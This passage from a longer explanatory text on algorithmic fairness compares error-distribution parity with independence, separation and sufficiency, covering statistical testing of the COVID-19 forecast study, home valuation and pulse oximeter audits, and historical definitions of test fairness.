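| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% |

The Anderson-Darling test rejected parity for all five models at the 1% level. In the second stage, means differed significantly for every model, and variances differed significantly for every model except Virginia's. Skewness differed significantly only for the ensemble, and kurtosis did not differ significantly for any model. Kurtosis reached 1,550 for the Johns Hopkins model, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. A few very inaccurate forecasts can therefore dominate such statistics, which helps explain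 why even large differences could be due to chance.

It is unclear which counties were worse off. Forecasts that are too low could leave a county with too few healthcare resources, but could also spare it some restrictions. The ensemble's gap of 4 percentage points is small compared with its typical error. Much of the gap seems to come from forecasts of zero cases, which were more common in white counties.

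Gursoy and Kakadiaris present the study as a motivation for further research, not as conclusive evidence. They caution that the official case counts were sometimes inaccurate, that the racial labels are debatable and that a measure based on actual policy decisions might be better. They also excluded county-weeks with fewer than 100 new cases, which could create a gap. In a small county, the weeks that pass this cutoff tend to be those in which cases were unexpectedly high, so the remaining forecasts look too low. If white counties tend to be smaller, the exclusion would affect them more.

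### When shuffling misleads

Shuffling labels assumes that the groups' errors have identical distributions. In this procedure, however, the auditor shuffles them only after the Anderson-Darling test has rejected that assumption. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain why this can produce false results. If the errors have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B in samples of size n_A and n_B, the variance of the difference in means is

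σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B.

Shuffling mixes the two groups, and the variance across shuffles is approximately

σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A.

Shuffling the group labels gives a standard error in which each group's variance is divided by the other group's sample size. This makes no difference if the sample sizes are equal, but suppose an auditor has 900 people from group A, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and 100 from group B, with a standard deviation of $3,000. The true standard error of the difference in means is $302, but shuffling gives $141. A test at the 5% level would then report a difference in about 36% of samples even if the means were equal. If the larger group had the larger spread instead, the test would miss most real differences of moderate size.

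The remedy is to divide the difference in means by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle. *Randomization Inference* (2024) compared the test with and without this correction in simulations based on the earnings of American men and women. The uncorrected test rejected equality too often, while the corrected test had about the right rate of false alarms.

In the COVID-19 study, 76% of the forecasts were for white counties, and the smaller group had the larger spread. For the Johns Hopkins model, shuffling would make the standard error about a quarter too small. The differences in means are large enough to remain significant with the corrected standard error. A more serious problem is that the forecasts are not independent, because the same county appears in many weeks and an unexpected national wave affects thousands of counties at once. The 44,000 forecasts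 therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

### Statistical significance and tolerance

Gursoy and Kakadiaris call a system fair if the Anderson-Darling test fails to reject parity. This is a mistake, because the test can fail to reject parity when the sample is too small to detect a difference. They argue that ten people can be enough for a permutation test at the 1% level, since there are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, and the two most extreme divisions make up only 0.8% of them. But to reach that level, every error in one group has to exceed every error in the other. If errors are normally distributed and the groups' true means differ by one standard deviation, this happens in only about 7% of samples.

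Large samples create the opposite problem, because even small differences can be significant. With 44,000 independent forecasts and the ensemble's standard deviations, a difference of one percentage point in mean error would be significant at the 1% level. Tiny gaps can be significant in moderate samples too. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) applies a different test to average predictions of students' grades in Portuguese. One model's averages for girls and boys differed by 0.07 points on a 20-point scale, and the p-value was 0.01.

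Equivalence testing deals with both problems by presuming that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies it to insurance-style fairness audits in which a regulator sets a tolerance and a model passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie within the tolerance. The table applies the method to a 4-point gap in mean error, using the ensemble's standard deviations and assuming independent forecasts and a 5-point tolerance.

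| Sample | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 forecasts | 3.4 to 4.6 points | Fail | Pass |
| 50 forecasts per group | −7.4 to 15.4 points | Pass | Not enough evidence to pass |

An auditor can test the whole error distribution in a similar way, for example by setting a limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' distributions.

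The burden of proof should also depend on the purpose of the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying that a gap exceeds the tolerance, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, from screening for possible problems, where the priority is to avoid missing them.

Setting the tolerance requires knowing how people use the predictions, because a small average gap can do serious harm. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are an example. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that England's health service had given COVID-19 patients to use at home. They checked 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

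On average, the readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin. An auditor who set a tolerance of 2 points for the mean error would have approved all five devices. But the health service told patients at home to seek help when a reading fell to 94% or below, and a small shift can move many readings across that line. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices gave readings above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for those with darker skin. False alarms were more common for patients with lighter skin.

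### Bias, variance and noise

Once an auditor finds a gap that matters, the developer needs to know its cause. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's average error into three parts, which for squared errors add up to the group's mean squared error.

| Part | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit the group's pattern, even on average over many training samples | A more flexible model |
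| Variance | Predictions change with the particular records used in training | More training records, especially from the affected group |
| Noise | People with the same features have different outcomes | Features that distinguish between them |

A group's mean squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the gaps in those three parts. Suppose the error is 12 in group B and 6 in group A, with 5 points of the difference coming from variance and 1 from noise. More records from group B could remove most of the gap, but removing the rest without making predictions worse for group A would require better features.

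Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. Bias and noise are hard to separate when there are many features, but noise cancels out when developers compare two models that use the same features. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that the analysis depends on the learning algorithm, the class of models and the number of training records, so developers have to repeat it if they change any of these. The method also explains only average errors, and two groups can have the same mean squared error even if the model overpredicts for one and underpredicts for the other.

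In one test, Chen and colleagues predicted the numerical ratings in book reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their analysis suggested that training on more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap.

In one study, a model used clinical notes from the first 48 hours to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Error rates differed among five ethnic groups, and white patients, the largest group, did not have the lowest. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. More training data reduced errors for every group and narrowed some of the gaps between groups.

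To find out where better features might help, Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic. Error rates ranged across the ethnic groups from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. Both topics are reasonable places to start collecting more information, but the ranges are uncertain because some groups were small. Asian patients made up only 2.2% of the sample, or about 570 people, and far fewer of them had cancer.

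### Better data for home valuations

Property taxes offer a much larger test of whether better data can reduce unequal errors. American counties tax homes on their estimated market value, so an overestimate raises the owner's bill. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared official valuations with 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023. In 98% of counties, the ratio of valuation to sale price tended to fall as the price rose, so owners of cheaper homes paid too large a share of the tax.

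The main cause is a lack of information. Buyers can see a leaking roof or a renovated kitchen, but assessors often know little more than a home's size and age. Their estimates therefore stay too close to the local average, so they are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Even the best model using the same limited data would have this problem to some extent, so the 98% figure is not evidence that assessors favoured wealthy owners.

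Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three property features and one with all available features. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. They then added neighbourhood data from the census to existing valuations in 1,619 counties. This produced significant changes in 238 counties, and both measures improved in 229. On average, valuations fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, although the census features did not include race. Most counties saw no significant change. The data did not identify the race of individual owners.

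Other recent audits of home valuations provide less evidence about error distributions. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) measured independence and separation, rather than error distributions, in models for 232,057 homes in San Antonio. *Predicting the Past* (2025) plotted a model's errors in estimating historical appraisals in Cincinnati against neighbourhood income and race, and reported no systematic pattern. Inspecting such plots can reveal large disparities, but cannot establish that the errors are within a given tolerance.

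Greater accuracy does not always make errors more equal. When homeowners appeal their valuations, the corrections usually lower estimates that were too high. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Appeals can therefore make valuations more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax onto people with cheaper homes.

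## How equal error distributions relate to the other three criteria

For a yes/no decision, the error (decision minus outcome) is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct decision. Error-distribution parity therefore requires false positives to make up the same share of every group, and likewise for false negatives. These shares are measured over the whole group, so they differ from the false positive rate, which is measured over actual negatives, and the false negative rate, which is measured over actual positives.

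### The 10/10 rule

Suppose the bank adopts a rule under which false positives make up 10% of each group and false negatives another 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 100 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 100 |
| True negatives | 400 | 700 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 100/200 = 50% |
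| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 100/200 = 50% |
| False omission rate | 100/500 = 20% | 100/800 = 12.5% |

This 10/10 rule satisfies parity exactly but violates independence, separation and sufficiency. Each group has 100 wrongly refused applicants, but in group B they come from only 200 applicants who would repay. An applicant who would repay therefore has a 50% chance of being refused in group B and a 20% chance in group A.

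If both groups have the same shares of false negatives and false positives, the group with the lower base rate always has the higher false negative rate, because it has fewer actual positives, and the lower false positive rate, because it has more actual negatives. At very low base rates the result is absurd. To meet the 10/10 standard for a third group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, the bank would have to refuse all 100 people who would repay and lend to 100 who would not.

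In the COMPAS data, where an outcome of 1 is a new arrest, parity would have reduced the gaps that ProPublica criticised without removing them. The ratings violated parity because 22% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants were false positives, while 14% of Black defendants and 19% of white defendants were false negatives. Suppose each group had instead matched the overall shares of 19% false positives and 16% false negatives. The false positive rates would then have been 39% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, instead of 45% and 23%. The false negative rates would have been 31% and 41%, instead of 28% and 48%.

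### Why parity conflicts with the other criteria

A group's selection rate counts its true and false positives, and its base rate counts its true positives and false negatives. The true positives cancel, which leaves

selection rate − base rate = share of false positives − share of false negatives.

Under parity, the right-hand side is the same in both groups, so the gap between their selection rates must equal the gap between their base rates. If the base rates differ, independence is impossible. For example, a perfect predictor satisfies parity and selects each group at its base rate, so its selection rates differ whenever the base rates do.

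Let t and f again be a group's true and false positive rates, and p its base rate. False negatives make up p(1 − t) of the group and false positives (1 − p)f. Separation requires t and f to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both shares can match only when t = 1 and f = 0, which means the predictor is perfect.

The proof for sufficiency has the same form. In a group with selection rate r, positive predictive value v and false omission rate w, false positives make up r(1 − v) of the group and false negatives make up (1 − r)w. If both shares are equal across the two groups but base rates differ, r must differ too. Sufficiency requires v and w to be the same in both groups, so the shares can match only when v = 1 and w = 0, which again makes the predictor perfect.

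If one kind of error never occurs, half of separation and half of sufficiency can still hold. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who would repay, and false positives make up 10% of each group. It lends to 600 people in A and 300 in B. The error distributions are equal, and both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false omission rate of zero. But the false positive rates are 20% in A and 12.5% in B, and the positive predictive values are 83% and 67%.

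### Overall accuracy equality

Overall accuracy equality requires only that the share of correct decisions be the same in every group. This amounts to error parity for absolute errors, because it counts false positives and false negatives equally. Gursoy and Kakadiaris expect absolute errors to rarely be the right measure, since overpredicting and underpredicting usually have different consequences.

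The measure hides a difference between the groups under the bank's 80/20 rule. The rule is 80% accurate in both groups, but its average error is zero in group A and +12 percentage points in group B, where most of the mistakes are loans that fail.

Equal accuracy is much easier than parity to combine with the main criteria. The 80/20 rule satisfies both equal accuracy and separation. Selecting 50% of A and 12.5% of B, with positive and negative predictive values of 90% in both groups, satisfies equal accuracy and sufficiency. Equal accuracy is also compatible with independence. Suppose the bank lends to 350 people in each group and makes as few mistakes as possible. It refuses 150 people in A who would repay and lends to 150 people in B who will not. Accuracy is 85% in both groups, but the average error is −15 points in A and +15 in B.

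Groups with equal accuracy also have equal error distributions if their average errors are equal. Accuracy determines the sum of the false positive and false negative shares, and the average error determines their difference, so when both are equal across groups, each share is too. An auditor who already has the groups' accuracies can therefore complete the test by checking whether the selection rate minus the base rate is the same in every group.

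### Probability scores cannot satisfy it

Equal error distributions are harder to achieve for a score than for a decision. If someone with a score of 0.6 repays, the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and if they don't, it is +0.6. As long as all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, everyone who repays has a negative error and everyone else has a positive one. The share of negative errors in a group therefore equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of errors, however good the score is.

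In the bank's population, 50% of errors in group A and 20% in group B would be negative, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two error distributions would be at least 0.30. With enough applicants, an Anderson-Darling test would reject parity for every such score, so the result could not be used to judge the model. A model could avoid this only by giving some people scores of exactly 0 or 1 and being right about them. For yes/no outcomes, the criterion is therefore useful for decisions but not for estimated probabilities.

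### The selection gap each criterion implies

Sufficiency also determines how far apart the selection rates must be. A group's base rate is w + r(v − w), so when v and w are each the same across groups, the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate gap divided by v − w. The table compares the four criteria, using one rule for each that the bank has already tried.

| Criterion | Bank's rule | Required gap in selection rates | Gap at the bank | Average error in A | Average error in B |
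|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 400 and 400 | 0 | 0 points | −10 points | +20 points |
| Separation | 80/20 | Base-rate gap × (true − false positive rate) | 18 points | 0 | +12 points |
| Error-distribution parity | 10/10 | Base-rate gap | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 60/10 | Base-rate gap ÷ (positive predictive value − false omission rate) | 60 points | +30 points | 0 |

For any informative but imperfect rule, separation makes the selection gap smaller than the base-rate gap and sufficiency makes it larger. The gap under equal error distributions always lies between the two. As predictions improve, the gaps under separation and sufficiency both move towards the base-rate gap of 30 points. A perfect predictor satisfies all three of these criteria but violates independence, which requires a selection gap of zero.

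Sufficiency may be impossible when predictions are poor. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of the false omission rate and the positive predictive value, so it must lie between them. The base rates of the bank's two groups differ by 30 points, so a decision rule whose false omission rate and positive predictive value are closer together than that cannot have the same two values in both groups.

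Matsui Smola and Smola use an identity that shows where a selection gap comes from. For decisions it becomes

selection gap = p_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B) + (p_A − p_B)(t_B − f_B).

The first two terms measure how differently the rule treats people in A and B who have the same outcome. The last term is the gap that would remain if the bank applied B's error rates to both groups.

| Rule | From different treatment of people with the same outcome | From different base rates | Selection gap |
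|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | −18.75 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 10/10 | 18.75 | 11.25 | 30 |
| 60/10 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Under the 10/10 rule, more than half of the selection gap arises because the bank is more likely to lend to people in A than to people in B with the same outcome. The split depends on the reference group. With A's error rates in the last term, the two parts are 12 and 18 points. With either reference group, an imperfect rule can match the base-rate gap exactly only if it treats people in A and B with the same outcome differently.

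### The same four positions in 1971

Psychologists found this ordering long before anyone applied it to machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether hiring and college admissions tests discriminated against Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the definitions researchers proposed over the following decade.

| Source | Condition | Closest modern criterion |
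|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | People equally likely to succeed in a job are equally likely to be hired | A form of individual fairness |
| Cleary, 1966 | Predictions from the test are not consistently too high or too low for a group | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike, 1971 | The number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same in every group | None |
| Cole, 1973 | People who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group | Equal true positive rates |
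| Linn, 1973 | Those selected succeed at the same rate in every group | Equal positive predictive values |
| Jones, 1973 | A group's average prediction equals its average outcome | None |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Two pairs of equal rates, one for people with the same outcome and one for people with the same decision | Separation and sufficiency |

Some of these researchers described a condition without recommending it. Linn did not advocate equal predictive values, and Petersen and Novick rejected both of their pairs because they thought each would require unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in that argument. Petersen and Novick believed that equal true positive and true negative rates require equal base rates, but the 80/20 rule is a counterexample.

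Darlington made the four early definitions comparable by writing them in terms of correlations. Let ρ_SG be the correlation between test score and group, ρ_YG the correlation between outcome and group, and ρ_SY the correlation between score and outcome. The four definitions give four values for ρ_SG. If the bank's decision replaces the score, each definition also describes one of the bank's rules exactly. In the bank's population, ρ_YG is 0.31.

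| Darlington's definition | ρ_SG must equal | Bank's rule | ρ_SY | ρ_SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | ρ_YG ÷ ρ_SY | 60/10 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | ρ_YG | 10/10 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | ρ_YG × ρ_SY | 80/20 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 and 400 | 0.53 | 0 |

Sufficiency (definition 1) requires the test's correlation with group, ρ_SG, to equal the outcome's correlation with group, ρ_YG, divided by the test's correlation with the outcome. Separation (definition 3) multiplies by that last correlation instead, and definition 2 sets ρ_SG equal to ρ_YG. The table of selection gaps has the same pattern. Darlington illustrated this with ρ_YG fixed at 0.2. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, ρ_SG must be 0.4 under definition 1, 0.2 under definition 2 and 0.1 under definition 3. A less accurate test may be more strongly related to group under definition 1, but must be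 less strongly related to it under definition 3. A test whose correlation with the outcome is below 0.2 cannot satisfy definition 1, because ρ_SG would have to exceed 1.

Conditions on correlations are weaker than the modern criteria. Definitions 1, 3 and 4 are equivalent to sufficiency, separation and independence, respectively, when the variables have a joint normal distribution. In general, though, a correlation can be zero even when the corresponding criterion is violated, because violations in opposite directions cancel. Definition 2 also differs slightly from equal average errors, since doubling every score changes the errors but not the correlations. The two conditions coincide when scores and outcomes have the same standard deviation, as they do under the 10/10 rule, which selects as many people as will repay.

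### Which errors are unrelated to group

Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Darlington showed definition 3 to be the only one of the four whose errors are uncorrelated with group. They explain that "errors" here means errors in estimating the outcome from the score. The algebra contradicts this. If a linear regression estimates Y from S, the covariance between its errors and group is proportional to

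ρ_YG − ρ_SY × ρ_SG.

This is zero when ρ_SG equals ρ_YG ÷ ρ_SY, which is definition 1. Their own summary of Darlington's definitions also equates definition 1 with a zero correlation between group and outcome when the score is held fixed. A difference in numbering doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because Cole's *Bias in Selection* gives definition 3 in the same form.

The remark would be correct for the reverse regression, which estimates the score from the outcome. Its errors have a covariance with group proportional to ρ_SG − ρ_SY × ρ_YG, and this is zero under definition 3. The likeliest explanation is that someone reversed the direction of the regression. With the plain difference between score and outcome, the answer changes again:

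| Error | Definition under which it is uncorrelated with group |
|---|---|
| Outcome minus its estimate from the score | 1 |
| Score minus outcome, if both have the same standard deviation | 2 |
| Score minus its estimate from the outcome | 3 |

A claim that a model's errors are unrelated to group is therefore ambiguous, because it can express a version of sufficiency, separation or error parity, depending on which error is meant.

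### Thorndike's ratio and constant differences

Thorndike's condition resembles parity because both tie selection rates to base rates. With base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B, Thorndike's condition requires the bank to select 2.5 times as large a share of A as of B. The 10/10 rule meets this requirement. Lending to 25% of A and 10% of B would also meet it, but the average errors would then differ, at −25 points for A and −10 points for B.

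*Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) identifies a deeper problem with the ratio, which usually leads to a different conclusion when the auditor counts rejections and failures instead. In the last example, the bank refuses 75% of A and 90% of B, a ratio of 0.83, but 50% of A and 80% of B would not repay, a ratio of 0.63. Petersen and Novick had already proved that if the ratios have to match under both counts and base rates differ, each group's selection rate must equal its base rate.

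The proposed remedy replaces the constant ratio with a constant difference. If two groups' selection rates differ by the same number of points as their base rates, then their rejection rates also differ by the same number of points as their failure rates. For yes/no decisions, this is equivalent to requiring that the groups have equal average errors.

The difference can become impossible to maintain when places are scarce. If the bank has funds for 500 loans, a gap of 30 points gives A 400 loans and B 100, compared with 357 and 143 under Thorndike's ratio. With funds for only 200 loans, the bank can still meet the ratio but not the difference, because A would have to receive 300 more loans than B. Error-distribution parity is then impossible too.

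Cole's worked cases show how much these choices matter in a competition for places. In one, there are 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but minority applicants have lower scores on average. About 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

| Selection model | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
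|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike's constant ratio | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Bonus for minority applicants, as Darlington suggested | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If the difference between selection rate and success rate had to be the same in both groups, about 4.7% of minority applicants and 23.8% of majority applicants would be selected, almost the same as choosing the highest predictions. Thorndike's condition, which instead requires the ratio of the two rates to be the same, would admit nearly three times as many minority applicants.

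The first model especially disadvantages a group when a test predicts poorly for it. In another case, Cole found that the model would admit no minority applicants, although 16% of them could succeed. Giving applicants who would succeed an equal chance of admission, whatever their group, would admit 17% of minority applicants. Across the cases, the largest falls in the success rate of those admitted under this change were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

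### Base-rate tracking

The condition that average errors be equal has returned under another name. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base-rate tracking, which in symbols is

E(S | A) − E(S | B) = P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1 | B).

Moving each group's terms to one side gives

E(S − Y | A) = E(S − Y | B).

Base-rate tracking requires the average error to be the same in both groups. In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no modern counterpart to Jones's 1973 condition, which requires each group's average error to be zero. Base-rate tracking is a slightly weaker version of Jones's condition, because it also allows a score that is 5 points too high on average in both groups.

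Calibration within groups implies base-rate tracking, because it makes both groups' average errors zero. The bank's calibrated score of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 therefore satisfies base-rate tracking, but it fails error-distribution parity, as any score that never equals 0 or 1 must. Error-distribution parity also implies base-rate tracking, because identical distributions have identical averages.

The reverse implications fail. Suppose the bank awards 500 loans in group A and 200 in group B by lottery. The selection rates match the base rates, so the average error is zero in both groups. But false positives and false negatives each make up 25% of A and 16% of B, and in each group an applicant who would repay is no more likely to get a loan than one who would not. Base-rate tracking restricts only group averages, so a model can satisfy it however badly it ranks the people within each group.

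Weak as the condition is, it is like calibration in being incompatible with equal error rates when scores are imperfect and base rates differ. This follows from the earlier proof of the Kleinberg theorem, and Stewart and co-authors published the result in 2024. For decisions, the table of selection gaps shows why. Under separation, the gap in selection rates is t − f times the gap in base rates, and t − f is less than 1 for any imperfect rule, whereas base-rate tracking requires the two gaps to be equal.

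The size of the conflict is easy to calculate for decisions. Under separation, the groups' average errors differ by

base-rate gap × (false negative rate + false positive rate).

For the 80/20 rule, this difference is 30 × 0.4, or 12 points. To keep it below 3 points with the same base rates, the bank would need error rates that add up to less than 10%. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, the 80/20 rule would miss base-rate tracking by just 2 points. So the theorem matters most when the groups' base rates differ greatly and error rates are high.

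A calibrated score satisfies sufficiency, and its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Decisions with equal predictive values also satisfy sufficiency, but their selection rates cannot match the base rates in both groups if the base rates differ, unless the decisions are perfect. This is because the selection rates of imperfect decisions differ between groups by more than the base rates do. The 60/10 rule's selection rate is 30 percentage points above the base rate in group A and equal to it in group B, even though the underlying score has an average error of zero in both.

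### Numerical outcomes

With numerical predictions, parity can hold alongside separation or sufficiency even when the groups differ and the model makes mistakes. Two examples show how, both with average outcomes of 60 in group A and 50 in group B.

In the first, a school predicts students' exam marks. The predictions have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 and average 60 in A and 50 in B. Luck on the day then adds or subtracts an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6, and this luck is unrelated to the prediction or the group:

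outcome = prediction + noise.

The error is the noise with its sign reversed, so it has the same distribution in both groups and parity holds. Sufficiency also holds, because students with the same prediction have the same distribution of marks whatever their group. But separation fails. Among students who scored 55, the average prediction was 56.8 in group A and 53.2 in group B, because noise had more often lowered the mark in A and raised it in B.

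In the second example, a machine grades essays whose true quality a panel of experts has established. True quality now has the standard deviation of 8, and the machine adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 6:

prediction = outcome + noise.

The error is again the noise, so parity holds. Essays of the same quality receive the same distribution of grades in both groups, so separation holds. Sufficiency fails this time, because among essays that the machine grades at 55, the average true quality is 56.8 in A and 53.2 in B.

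Separation gives errors the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome. If that distribution is also the same at every outcome, parity follows even if one group has more high outcomes. Sufficiency also leads to parity if the errors follow the same distribution at every prediction. Yes/no decisions cannot meet either condition unless they are perfect, since someone with outcome 1 can have an error of −1 or 0 but never +1.

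Some numerical models satisfy separation and sufficiency and also have equal error distributions. One is the earlier loan example, in which the bank predicts that each borrower will repay either 75% or 25% of a loan. For both predictions, the errors spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25, so the two groups have the same error distribution even though group A receives most of the high predictions.

But separation and sufficiency together do not guarantee parity. Suppose a model predicts 70 for two thirds of group A and one third of group B, and 40 for everyone else. In both groups, the outcome is 80 or 60 equally often when the prediction is 70, and 45 or 35 equally often when it is 40. Separation holds because each outcome occurs with only one prediction. Sufficiency holds because group makes no difference to outcomes among people with the same prediction. Yet 67% of people in A have a 10-point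 error, compared with 33% in B, and everyone else has a 5-point error. This pattern can occur with house prices, since valuations of expensive homes tend to be off by more dollars. Measuring errors as a percentage may reduce the difference or reverse it.

Independence is still impossible in all these examples because the groups' average outcomes differ by 10 points. If their average errors are equal, their average predictions must also differ by 10 points, whatever the shape of the noise. Independence and equal error distributions can both hold if two groups have the same average outcome but different spreads. Suppose a model predicts 60 for half of each group and 40 for the other half. In group A, everyone's outcome is 50. In group B, the people predicted 60 get 70 and the people predicted 40 get 30. In both groups, half the errors are +10 and half are −10.

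### Whether parity is a form of equal opportunity

Gursoy and Kakadiaris divide fairness criteria between "equal outcome", which requires predictions to be independent of group, and "equal opportunity", which requires this only among people with the same merit, such as the same actual outcome. They put the older requirement of equal average errors under equal opportunity. Their own criterion extends that requirement to the whole distribution of errors, so it seems to belong there too.

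By their definition, equal opportunity is separation, and neither separation nor parity implies the other. The 10/10 rule satisfies parity, but people who would repay have an 80% chance of a loan in one group and a 50% chance in the other. The 80/20 rule gives them the same chance in both groups but violates parity. The exam predictions satisfy parity but fail separation, even though the outcome is numerical, which is the setting Gursoy and Kakadiaris had in mind.

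This classification is right for a model like the essay grader, whose errors are unrelated to the true value, as many measuring instruments' errors are designed to be, but it is wrong for a typical forecast. Training a model to minimise squared error pulls its predictions towards the average, so it tends to predict too little for people with high outcomes and too much for people with low ones. Its errors therefore depend on the outcome. If parity holds for such a forecast, it is more likely to accompany sufficiency than equal opportunity.

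## Choosing a criterion and defending the choice

Many writers on algorithmic fairness start from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The principle does not select a criterion, because people disagree about which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. The principle supports separation if people with the same outcome are alike, sufficiency if people with the same score are alike, and independence if whole groups are alike in everything that ought to matter.

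To defend a choice of criterion, a developer needs facts and moral judgements that a table of counts does not contain. These concern how accurate the recorded outcomes are, why base rates differ between groups, how much harm each kind of mistake does and what alternatives to the decision exist.

### Doubts about the recorded outcome

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, traced much of the disagreement to unstated beliefs about measurement. A college may want to admit students with grit, but it sees only their answers to a survey about grit. Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", such data reflect people's real qualities, so a gap between groups in the data is real. Under the worldview "we're all equal", the groups have the same qualities and the gap comes from the measurement. As a possible example, the paper cites research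 which found that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

The effect of equal selection rates depends on which worldview is correct. If the groups are equally qualified, equal rates undo the distortion in the data. If they are not, equal rates discriminate against the better-qualified group, because some of its members lose places to less qualified people.

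Doubts about the data are not enough to justify independence. In an earlier example, a clerk failed to enter 100 repayments from group B, so its recorded base rate was 20% when the true rate was 30%. The true base rates of groups A and B still differed by 20 points, and a bank that discovered the error could correct its records.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that independence does not rely on the records, which makes it more attractive when nobody can correct them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the two worldviews to a court that predicts reoffending from arrest records, which may overstate one group's reoffending. The court cannot observe the true rates, so it has to make an assumption about them whether it chooses independence or relies on the arrest records.

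### Unjust causes of a real gap

A gap can also be real but unjust. Reuben Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) gives the example of women whose credit histories look worse than men's. The histories would be misleading if this was because lenders gave men more time to pay, but accurate if it was because more women are single parents and find it harder to repay.

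*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) argued that "we're all equal" blurs this distinction. Groups can have equal potential at birth and unequal abilities later, because schools, money and family connections affect how far people develop their potential. The women in Binns's example are not responsible for the lenders' leniency towards men, and they may not be responsible for the social arrangements that leave them with less money either. If their lack of responsibility is a reason to correct for misleading records, it also seems to be a reason to correct for unjust circumstances.

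This suggests that, as a general rule, independence is the right criterion if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement error or injustice produced the gap. Applying this rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians think that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class does not influence them and the system does as much as possible for the worst-off. Others see nothing unjust in the advantage children gain when their parents read them bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures.

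Hertweck and colleagues then rejected the rule because of two counterexamples. In one, discrimination has left one group poor, so more of its mothers live near factories whose pollution raises the risk of a severe congenital disorder. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The poorer group receives the therapy more often, which violates independence. But to equalise the rates, doctors would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy one migraines. No one could reasonably want that, even though injustice caused the gap.

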